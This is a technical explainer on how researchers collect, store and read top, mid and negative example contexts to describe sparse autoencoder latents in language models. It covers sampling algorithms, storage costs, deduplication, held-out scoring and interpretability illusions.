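# Top, mid and negative example contexts for interpreting sparse autoencoder latents

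## Sparse autoencoder latents and the three kinds of stored example

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called latents. Each latent consists of a direction in the larger model's internal space and a number for how strongly the latent fires on each word of text. Training doesn't tell researchers what a latent means, so they or a second language model read excerpts on which it fires and write a description that fits. The description depends heavily on whether the saved excerpts include only those where the latent fires most strongly, or also some where it fires moderately and some where it doesn't fire.

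### From activation vectors to latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector x, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents what the model has computed about that token so far. The vector also depends on the earlier text, so "the" in a mathematics paper and "the" in a recipe have different vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a latent for "the" in mathematical text.

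The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. Where the numbers are the outputs of single neurons, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest that this is due to superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own combination of neurons and few concepts come up at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that if this hypothesis holds, one should be able to find a set of directions such that adding up a few of them rebuilds any given activation vector.

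An SAE learns such a set. Its encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list z, with one entry per latent:

z = f(W_enc x + b)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and f is a function that sets most of its inputs to zero. A common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To compute one latent's activation with ReLU, the encoder multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry in the latent's row of W_enc, adds up the products and the latent's offset, and keeps the result if it is positive. A negative offset therefore works as a threshold. The latent fires only when x extends far enough along the latent's direction for the sum of the products to exceed that threshold, and the activation is the amount of the excess.

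The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from z:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a fixed offset plus a sum of directions, each weighted by its latent's activation. Latents at zero add nothing. (Some papers subtract the decoder's offset from x before encoding. That changes only what b contains.)

Training minimizes the sum of the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty λ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of all activations times a constant λ. A latent's firing therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and on most tokens most latents cannot do this. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents.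 Both methods rely on an assumption described in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image often contains very few.

An SAE typically has far more latents than are active on any one token. Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the SAE they examined most closely, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In most of the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), only about 30 to 60 latents are non-zero on an average token. In language-model work, the SAE processes one token's vector at a time (*Latent Terms*, 2026), so each token has its own short list of active latents.

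This procedure doesn't attach words to latents. The SAE is trained only to reconstruct x using a small number of active latents, and Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe latents as unlabelled variables whose meaning people have to infer. These inferences can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent whose activation alone separates Italy-related items from others in a test dataset almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989 (the chance that a random positive item gets a higher value than a random negative one). GPT-4o described the same latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors". That description wouldn't lead a reader to guess Italy, but it may be incomplete rather than false, because the test covers only one dataset and doesn't show what else the latent fires on.

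### How a latent's activations are distributed

Suppose a researcher runs a large corpus through the model and records one latent's activation on every token. Nearly all of the values are zero, because if 50 out of 131,072 latents fire on a typical token, as in the counts above, the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600. Many fire less often than that. Bricken and colleagues put the usual range between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When a latent does fire, weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, and few come near the maximum. Paulo and colleagues compare this pattern to zero-inflated data, which has a spike at zero and a separate distribution for all other values.

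The text a latent responds to often varies with how strongly it fires, which is why examples are sampled at more than one activation level. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script because a program can recognise Arabic characters without human judgement. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% above an activation of 5. A reader shown only the strongest examples would therefore see almost nothing but Arabic and miss the other text that accounts for most of the weakest activations.

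Weak activations are less well understood. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one, so that unrelated text pushes the latent slightly above its threshold. They also argue that readers should care most about strong activations, because these have a larger effect on the model's predictions. This argument is strong for their one-layer model but, as they concede, relies on conjecture for deeper networks.

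Some latents do not have this shape at all. Of the 4,096 latents in that SAE, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million; Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their analysis. At the other extreme, several studies have found latents that fire on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues, as its title announces, that these reflect real computation in the model. They are awkward to read from examples whatever their status. If a latent fired on a tenth of all tokens at random, only about one 64-token excerpt in 850 would contain no firing. (Real firings cluster, so the true share is higher.)

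### Top, mid and negative contexts

A context is a short excerpt of text, often 32 to 128 tokens long, that researchers save together with the latent's activation on each token. Researchers usually rank contexts by their highest activation, so an excerpt ranks high even if the latent activates very strongly on one token and not at all on thirty others. The saved contexts of one kind for one latent form an example store.

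**Top contexts** are the contexts in the corpus where the latent activates most strongly.

**Mid contexts** are those in which the latent fires, but below its highest activations. The researcher samples them by a stated rule. One common rule is to rank all activating contexts by strength, divide the ranking into ten equal parts (deciles), and draw from each. Mid contexts show the range of text that activates the latent. For the Arabic latent, they would include text that is missing from the top of the ranking.

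**Negative contexts** contain no token on which the latent fires, so they show the limits of what it responds to. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a latent that is most active on the English words "living room" and does not fire on French. Someone who saw only activating contexts could reasonably describe it as "living rooms", but couldn't tell whether it tracks the idea or the English phrase. French sentences about living rooms, on which the latent does not fire, show that it tracks the English phrase.

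Those French sentences are hard negatives, which a researcher picks because they resemble the contexts in which the latent fires. Random negatives are easy to find for a rare latent because it doesn't fire on almost any excerpt, but a random excerpt about mortgage rates gives little evidence of whether the latent distinguishes English descriptions of living rooms from French ones.

### Collecting, describing and scoring

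In Paulo and colleagues' version, turning contexts into descriptions takes three steps. First, they run the model and the SAE over a broad corpus and record the activations. Second, they select contexts for each latent and show them, with the active tokens marked, to a language model called the explainer, which writes a description. Third, another model, the scorer, receives the description and contexts the explainer has not seen, and must identify where the latent fires.

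In their worked illustration, the explainer receives fragments containing "will return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and writes that the latent responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. The scorer then receives five further fragments, including one about the term "regression" and another naming a baritone, and marks three as activating and two as silent. Comparing those marks with the recorded activations gives the score. SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, follows much the same procedure, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses that procedure to measure interpretability.

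Paulo and colleagues thus treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier of contexts. They do this because, when a latent is zero almost everywhere, whether it fires, rather than how strongly, accounts for most of the variation in its activation. Three measures distinguish the ways such a classifier can fail.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of activating contexts that the description correctly accepts. Many papers call it recall. A description that is too narrow has low sensitivity.
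- **Specificity** is the share of negative contexts that the description correctly rejects. It falls when the description is too broad.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted contexts in which the latent really fires, when activating and silent contexts occur at their natural frequency.

Precision can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high. For example, suppose a latent fires in one context out of a thousand, and its description has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million contexts, the latent fires in 1,000, and the scorer accepts 900 of these. The scorer also accepts 1% of the 999,000 contexts where the latent is silent, or 9,990. The latent therefore fires in only 900 of the 10,890 accepted contexts, so precision is about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of activating and silent contexts, the same description would have a precision of about 99%.

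The choice of examples affects specificity and sensitivity in opposite directions. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top contexts alone had higher specificity and lower sensitivity than those written from the whole range. Descriptions can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "all instances of *stop*" scored highly. That description covers every case where the neuron fires, but also a lot of text where it doesn't.

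### Origins and vocabulary

That neuron comes from the project that started automated description at scale. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then checked whether neurons fire on all and only the text that fits their descriptions, and found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions. Later the same year, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents and changed the sampling. They worried that many neurons with mixed meanings look clean in their top examples and reveal the mixture only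 at lower activations, so their human rater scored examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation. For each latent, they gave Claude 2, the explainer, 49 examples: ten from the top, two from each of twelve other levels, five at random, and ten in which the top tokens appeared in other surroundings. These include top, mid and negative contexts, some of them hard negatives, though the paper doesn't use those names.

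Later papers differ in which examples they use. In 2026, Liu and Deng still describe prompting a language model with top-activating examples as the dominant approach. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) adds five randomly drawn activating contexts to the five strongest, on the grounds that the strongest are so similar that the explainer focuses too much on their surface wording. It lists no negative contexts among the evidence for its explainer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares average activations on "maximally activating" and "low-activating" samples. "Low-activating" could cover samples where the latent fires weakly, samples where it does not fire, or both, so it is worth checking how a paper uses the term.

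Other terms also vary between papers. Many papers call a latent a feature, and a description may be called an explanation, an interpretation or a label. The names of measures are the most likely to mislead. When Bricken and colleagues write that a latent has high specificity for Arabic script, they mean that Arabic is usually present when the latent fires, which is the sensitivity of the description "Arabic script". They use sensitivity to mean that the latent usually fires when Arabic is present, which is the description's precision. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* calls its score the average precision of the judge's predictions, but its formula gives the share of all sequences, activating or silent, that the judge gets right. That is accuracy, which depends on how many silent sequences the test contains.

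## Collecting and storing the examples

To collect a latent's top, mid and negative contexts, a researcher has to run a large amount of text through the model and decide what to keep. If 50 latents fire on each token, 10 million tokens produce about 500 million non-zero activations, but a reader will look at perhaps a hundred contexts per latent. The researcher first chooses a corpus and a context length, then runs the model and the SAE, records the activations, fills the top, mid and negative stores, removes duplicates, and sets contexts aside for testing descriptions.

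### Corpus, context length and coverage

A latent can have examples only if the corpus contains text on which it fires. Paulo and colleagues counted how often such text was missing for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google. They used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, in contexts of 256 tokens, and compared the results with those for longer contexts, another corpus and a smaller SAE. The last column includes latents that never fired.

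| Latents in the SAE | Corpus | Tokens per context | Never fired | Fired at most 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | not reported |
| 131k | the Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | not reported | about 10% |

The SAE was trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues consider the Pile, another large text collection, closer to its training data than RedPajama. Only 1% of its latents never fired on the Pile, so nearly all of the 15% that never fired on RedPajama do fire on other text. A latent that doesn't fire in one run is therefore not necessarily dead. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its own training data. They don't explain why more latents fire in longer contexts, but some may respond to text more than 256 tokens back, which a 256-token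 context can't include.

The cutoff of 200 firings is close to what their procedure uses. They show the explainer 40 activating contexts and score the description on another 100, so each latent needs 140 contexts. A latent often fires several times in one passage, so 200 firings may fall in far fewer than 200 contexts. A latent at the rare end of the usual range, which fires once in a million tokens, would fire about ten times in this run, and collecting 200 firings would take about 200 million tokens.

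For latents below the cutoff, a researcher can run more text and keep only what activates them, or mark them as having too few examples. Describing them from only six or seven contexts is riskier, because those may all come from one website. The latents that do fire score about equally well on either corpus, so the main drawback of a poorly matched corpus is that some latents don't fire on it.

### Running the model and recording activations

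The researcher runs the model on each full context, applies the SAE to every token's vector, and records each non-zero activation with its latent, its token's position in the corpus, and its strength. The researcher then selects shorter excerpts for reading. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, show 32-token excerpts although the model processed 256 tokens at a time. The saved activations should come from the full run, because running the model on the 32 tokens alone removes the earlier text, which changes the vectors, and the latent may no longer fire.

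Start-of-text tokens need separate treatment. Many models use a special token at the beginning of every context. Since nothing precedes it, its activation vector is the same each time, and a latent that fires on it fires equally strongly in all of the roughly 39,000 contexts that make up 10 million tokens. If that is also the latent's highest activation, every context has the same maximum, so the "top" store is an arbitrary selection. There are also no negative contexts, because the latent fires in every context.

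In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the unusually large values that language models produce at a few token positions. In Llama 3.1, these values occur mostly on the start token, and they report 62 latents that fire almost exclusively there. Only 3% of these latents reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random initialization, so we would learn little about the model from even a careful description of one.

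Dropping the first position doesn't always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variation among activation vectors, but only 3% once the first position is dropped. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7% because the large values also occur at other positions. In Gemma 2 2B, it falls from 77% to only 67%, then to 15% when all special tokens are dropped too.

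A reasonable rule is to ignore tokens that the SAE's developers excluded from training. Paulo and colleagues discarded start-token activations for Gemma after hearing privately that its SAEs had not been trained on them. According to Delisle and Tan, the public collections Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope all exclude start, end and padding tokens. If it is unknown which tokens were excluded, saving each token's position helps readers notice if all of a latent's highest activations are at position zero.

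### Filling the three stores

The program ranks each context by its peak, the latent's highest activation in it.

For **top contexts**, the usual tool is a heap, a list arranged so that the program can find its smallest entry immediately. Suppose each latent has a heap with room for K = 100 contexts. Once the heap is full, the program compares each new context's peak with the smallest peak in the heap. If the new peak is lower, the program discards the new context; otherwise, the new context replaces the one with the smallest peak. At the end, the heap contains the latent's 100 strongest contexts in the corpus.

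Replacements soon become rare. If the contexts arrive in random order, the nth activating context is among the K strongest so far with probability K/n, so N activating contexts lead to about K(1 + ln(N/K)) insertions. Even a latent that fires in all 39,000 contexts would cause only about 700.

**Mid contexts** are a random sample from each band of activation strength, such as each decile. Reservoir sampling can draw this sample without storing the whole band. The program stores the first k contexts that fall in the band. After that, it keeps the nth context with probability k/n, replacing a stored context chosen at random.

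Every context in the band then has the same chance of ending up in the sample. Suppose that after n − 1 arrivals, each context is in the store with probability k/(n − 1). The nth context enters the store with probability k/n, so it displaces a given stored context with probability (k/n) × (1/k) = 1/n. Each earlier context is therefore in the store with probability k/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = k/n, the same as the new one.

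A context's decile depends on the complete ranking, so the program cannot determine which reservoir to put a context in when it arrives. Suppose a context with a peak activation of 3.2 arrives halfway through the corpus and lies in the middle of the ranking so far. If the second half contains many medical papers on which the latent fires more strongly, that context may finish in the bottom fifth.

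One solution is to make two passes. The first records the peaks and finds the boundaries between deciles, and the second fills the reservoirs. If the first pass saves every non-zero activation, the second doesn't need to run the model again. Each record needs four bytes for the latent, four for the token's position in the corpus and two for the activation, so the 500 million records from 10 million tokens take 5 GB. A billion tokens would take 500 GB, and it may then be better to run the model twice.

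The alternative is to estimate the boundaries from a random pilot sample and then make a single pass. If the pilot contains n activating contexts, the share of contexts that really lies below an estimated boundary at quantile q has a standard error of about √(q(1 − q)/n). At the median this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 contexts and 10 points for 25, which is as wide as a whole decile. Estimation thus works badly for rare latents, but these don't need it, because a researcher can keep all of their activating contexts and sort them at the end. (Bands with boundaries at fixed activation values avoid the problem but may hold very unequal numbers of contexts.)

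To collect negative contexts, the program samples excerpts at random and keeps those where the latent's activation is exactly zero on every token. It rejects few excerpts, because a latent that fires on one token in 2,600 is active in at most about one 32-token excerpt in 80.

The check that a latent is silent in a negative context has to use the full record of activations. A context missing from the top and mid stores may still activate the latent, since that same latent fires about 3,800 times in 10 million tokens and the stores hold only a small part of those activations. The record should also include weak activations, even if dropping them would save space, because contexts where the latent fires weakly would otherwise pass as silent.

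The researcher also has to decide how much text the latent must be inactive on for a negative example. A latent can be inactive throughout a 32-token excerpt but fire strongly ten tokens before it begins. Requiring inactivity across the whole 256-token context is stricter, and either rule is defensible if the stored data records which one applies. In a TopK SAE, a zero can also mean that the latent responded to the token but k others responded more strongly.

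### Storage and the length of excerpts

A store of 100 contexts of 32 tokens for each of 131,072 latents contains

131,072 × 100 × 32 = 419,430,400

token records. A record needs about six bytes, four for the token's number in the vocabulary (two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens) and two for the activation, so the store takes about 2.5 GB. That fits easily on a laptop. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, however, and a store of this size for one SAE at each layer comes to about 106 GB.

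Much of this is repeated text, since one passage can be an example for dozens of latents. Instead of the text, the researcher can save an eight-byte pointer to its place in the corpus, along with the 32 activations. This cuts each context from 192 bytes to 72 and the total to about 0.9 GB. Negative contexts need only the pointer, because all of their activations are zero. The pointers work as long as the researcher keeps an unchanged copy of the corpus.

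Pointers also help when excerpts are too short. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to work for most latents but to miss those that respond to longer stretches of text, which they leave for future work. With longer excerpts, they would have to show fewer examples or pay for a stronger explainer. Using 128 tokens per excerpt would also increase the store from 2.5 GB to 10 GB. With pointers, a reader who finds no pattern in 32 tokens can look at the preceding 200 without anyone having to store them for every latent.

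To interpret some latents, an explainer needs each excerpt's position as well as its text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes latents that track how far a token is from the start of the input, the last paragraph break or the start of the sentence. An excerpt from the middle of a page doesn't show how far it is from the start of the input, so an explainer would look for a pattern in the words and might well propose one. The paper identifies these latents by correlating token position with the strength of each latent's direction over 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens.

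### Duplicates and shared documents

Text such as licence notices, cookie warnings and product templates appears on thousands of web pages. Copies of one passage produce nearly the same peak activation, so they tend to enter the heap together and fill a top store with near-identical examples.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, removed duplicates from the examples they took from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent of many published SAEs. They ranked a latent's saved examples by peak activation, discarded those with invalid records, and removed any excerpt that matched another, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. They kept up to 12 of the remaining examples, each with up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. This method removes exact copies but misses near-copies, such as two notices that differ only in a date. Finding those would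 require comparing how many short word sequences two excerpts share.

Removing duplicates will discard some examples, so the heap should have room for more than the researcher needs, say 300 contexts for a final store of 100. In the mid store, a sample without duplicates still shows the variety of text on which the latent fires, but no longer shows how often each kind occurs, so the researcher should save the number of copies of each example.

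Different excerpts from one document cause a subtler bias, because they share a subject, a writer and many names. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* includes an experiment on this with a latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers gave the explainer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, five randomly drawn examples, either all from the same context (one continuous input text) or from different contexts.

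When all the examples came from one text, the descriptions of a single latent included references to the *Beautiful Creatures* book series, mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, and trauma in children. With examples from different texts, the same latent was described as being about "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", or about naming a specific concept. A reader who saw only the Greta Van Fleet description would have no reason to doubt it, but it would fail on almost any other document.

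The researchers caution that a description of any latent may overfit to a single text, so some loss of detail across texts is expected. The published comparison covers only one latent, with ten descriptions from each condition. But the researchers suspect that in this case the detailed descriptions are partly true, and that the latent represents whatever the current text is mainly about.

A second experiment supports them. This latent has a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, and the researchers steered the model towards one or the other as it continued a text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to excerpts on which the first latent fires or to excerpts on which its partner fires. The judge could not decide in 4% of cases when the excerpts came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Ten other pairs, also chosen because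 steering worked well on them, gave similar results.

By default, the researcher should store at most one context per document and save a document number with each. If the descriptions for a latent are vague, the researcher can draw several contexts from one document, then several from another, and see whether the latent has a clear meaning within each.

### Setting contexts aside for testing

The document number also matters when the researcher splits the contexts between the explainer and the scorer. If both receive excerpts from the same article about Greta Van Fleet, the explanation "mentions of Greta Van Fleet" will pass the test.

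Delisle and Tan avoid this by dividing the corpus. They take Wikipedia articles that the SAE did not train on and use about 500,000 tokens for writing descriptions and another 500,000 for testing them, with no article in both sets. This division is easiest to make before the run, with separate heaps and reservoirs for each set, so that each has its own strongest contexts. If the researcher instead fills one heap and gives the first 40 contexts to the explainer, the scorer receives none of the latent's strongest contexts.

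Splitting a corpus in half leaves fewer examples of rare latents in each half. A latent that fires once in 50,000 tokens would fire about ten times in each half of Delisle and Tan's corpus, too few for the 100 activating contexts that Paulo and colleagues use for scoring. Researchers studying rare latents must therefore either use a larger corpus or accept a less certain score.

Ready-made examples make it hard to separate the examples used to write a description from those used to test it. Meng and colleagues wanted reliable descriptions to train on, so they had a language model compare Neuronpedia's descriptions with each latent's saved top examples. Those descriptions were also written from top-activating examples, and the two sets probably overlap. The comparison can show that a description fits the examples used to write it, but it gives little evidence about other text.

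### What a public dashboard contains

Many people read latents on a dashboard instead of running a corpus through the model themselves. The dashboard's builders have already chosen the corpus, the number and length of the contexts, and whether to include examples besides the strongest activations, so these choices are worth checking.

Neuronpedia's page for latent 129,691 in a 131k SAE on layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. That is 3.1 million tokens, less than a third of what Paulo and colleagues used. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in this sample. Each prompt is also half as long as theirs, which provides less context for latents that depend on distant text.

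The page gives this latent a density of 0.020%, or about 630 firings if the figure comes from the same prompts. GPT-4o mini described the latent as "concepts related to contrasting elements or qualities in various contexts". The page also lists tokens that the latent makes more likely to be the model's next word, including "backdrop" and "contrast". Both fit the description, and the list doesn't depend on saved examples.

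However, a 2026 copy of the page shows "No Known Activations" in place of the examples. The latent must fire sometimes, given the density shown above that message, but a reader of that copy has no text to compare with the description and would need to collect new contexts to check it.

Stored examples may not support a description of a latent. Meng and colleagues read the top examples on Neuronpedia for 200 randomly chosen latents from one layer of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the examples for 155 of them. For the other 45, they judged the existing description accurate in 23 cases and inaccurate in 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct description. These are the researchers' own judgements of a single layer, and the share could be quite different elsewhere. The 155 latents may lack a clear meaning, or the saved excerpts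 may not show it. A reader could investigate which is true only with longer excerpts, weaker activations or a different corpus.

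## Choosing and reading top contexts

People usually start interpreting a latent by reading its top contexts, because its pattern is clearest there. But these contexts are a tiny, unusual part of the text on which the latent fires. Someone who treats them as typical may write a description that is too narrow, or one that reflects the corpus more than the model.

### Why strong activations are easier to read

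Suppose a latent's learned direction lies at a slight angle to the concept it represents. It picks up 95% of that concept's strength in an activation vector, but also 20% of the strength of an unrelated concept. With a threshold of 1, a token that expresses only the intended concept at strength 10 produces an activation of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. A token that expresses only the unrelated concept at strength 10 produces 2 − 1 = 1. The latent fires on both tokens, but the unrelated one ranks near the bottom. The unrelated concept would need a strength of 47.5 for its token to rank as high as the intended one.

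Bricken and colleagues checked whether interpretations fit better at high activations. One of them scored latents and neurons blind, using a rubric with four parts: how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations, how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely, and how specific it was. He scored each level of activation separately against one overall hypothesis for the unit, and higher levels fitted the hypotheses better than lower ones. The median score was 12 for levels of latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form any hypothesis. They considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called that cutoff very subjective.

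He scored only 412 levels across 162 latents and neurons, about two and a half of the eleven levels for each. He was also a co-author, and the model he studied had one layer.

Their latent for DNA sequences shows the same trend. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the latent often fired where a program for recognising DNA found none. In all but two of the disagreements they displayed, however, the text was DNA, and the program had missed it because of a space or an unexpected character. So when weak activations don't fit a description, the description may be too strict.

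*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extended the work to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. It compared a latent's activations on excerpts of natural text with ratings of how strongly each excerpt expressed the latent's proposed concept. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses a similar test. GPT-4o mini rates each excerpt 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. FADE drops the excerpts rated 1 and calculates a purity score, which is near one when the strongest activations occur only on text that expresses the concept.

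Average purity was 0.71 for 1,000 randomly chosen latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the best-scoring number of examples, compared with 0.62 for neurons in that layer. Many descriptions therefore fail on some strongly activating text. A low score could mean that the latent responds to several things or that the explainer described it badly.

### Near-copies

The top few contexts of a common latent are a tiny, extreme sample of its firings. *SAE Interprets MoE* ran 1.5 billion tokens through SAEs with 1,048,576 latents, of which at most 100 fire on each token, so an average latent could fire up to about 143,000 times. The paper gave its explainer the five strongest contexts, whose peaks are about 0.0035% of that many firings.

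Because these five contexts were often so alike that the explainer focused on their wording, the researchers added the five random contexts. They list the two groups under separate headings in the prompt and tell the explainer that the random group guards against over-fitting to extreme cases. The remedy is plausible, but they report the problem as an observation and don't compare descriptions written with and without the random contexts.

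A larger corpus can make the problem worse. A licence notice that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear about 150 times in 1.5 billion. If nothing else activates the latent as strongly, copies of the notice would fill a store of 100 top contexts.

A latent can also respond to the repeated wording itself. Puri and colleagues describe a latent that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but not strongly on other sentences about belts. An explainer had described it as "belt". Someone who finds one phrase in every top context should look further down the ranking for contexts without it. If a varied sample contains none, the phrase probably belongs in the description.

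### Outliers

A few contexts may also rank near the top because they are odd. In the example above, unrelated text could rank there if its activation vector were large enough. Puri and colleagues try to avoid such cases by sampling from a wider band. They run about 89 million sentences through the model, rank them by highest activation, keep the top 1,000, and give the explainer a random 5, 15 or 50 of these.

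They didn't test this rule against taking the first few sentences. Their descriptions score higher than Neuronpedia's for the same SAE, but they used different prompts and prepared the text differently, so the sampling rule may not be the reason.

A band of 1,000 sentences also covers a different share of the activating sentences for each latent. In their corpus of about 2.3 billion tokens, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand fires about 2.3 million times, so the band holds only a tiny fraction of its activating sentences, all from the strong extreme. If a latent fires once in a million tokens, or about 2,300 times, the same band may include nearly half of the sentences that activate it. For rare latents, it's better to limit the band to a share of the activating contexts, such as the strongest tenth.

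Showing the explainer 50 sentences from the band instead of 5 helped a little. It raised average clarity for SAE latents from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. Clarity is zero if text written to fit the description activates the latent no more than random text does, and one if such text always activates it more. The 50 sentences took up about 2,500 tokens, compared with 333 for the 5.

### Different corpora, different meanings

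Top contexts can also show a clear pattern that disappears on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they took one 768-number vector from BERT's final layer and treated each number as a neuron. Then they found the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly.

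On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, they begin with a date and describe an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, characters take a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Any one of these lists would support a confident description that is wrong for the other two datasets.

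To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Two annotators judged every set.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
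| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. More troubling, the top sentences along random directions had patterns about as often as those for neurons, though there is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything. A clear pattern in ten top contexts is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents one concept.

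Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the furthest sentences in a given direction differ between datasets. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in a direction are often close to one another and share a subject, whatever the direction represents. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, and another recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions.

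Outliers contributed to the illusion too. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences, so outliers can't fully explain it.

These figures may not apply to SAE latents, because the study looked at neurons and at one vector per sentence. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so every dataset produces a top ten, even one that contains nothing relevant to that neuron. Irrelevant datasets are easier to spot with a latent, because it is zero on most text. If its highest activation is 14 on web pages and 0.8 on novels, a reader knows to give the pattern in the novels little weight.

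As a control relevant to this worry, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them convincingly. This suggests that the richer patterns in the original SAE depend on what the model learned, although it doesn't show that a pattern from one corpus will hold on another.

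### A pattern at the top can be narrower than the latent

Even if all the contexts in a varied and unbiased top set share a property, other activating contexts may lack it, because the researcher chose the top contexts for how strongly they activate the latent.

Suppose a latent responds to written instructions. Assembly manuals produce activations of about 3 and recipes about 8, perhaps because recipes state their instructions more directly. The top contexts are then all recipes, and the description "cooking instructions" fits all of them. Reading more top contexts won't correct the description if the strongest 1,000 are also recipes. It will have low sensitivity because it excludes the manuals, which also activate the latent.

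Similar contexts share many properties. If the top contexts are all instructions to preheat an oven to a certain temperature, then the labels "recipes", "temperatures", "commands" and "kitchen appliances" fit equally well. Choosing between them requires activating contexts that have some of these properties and lack others.

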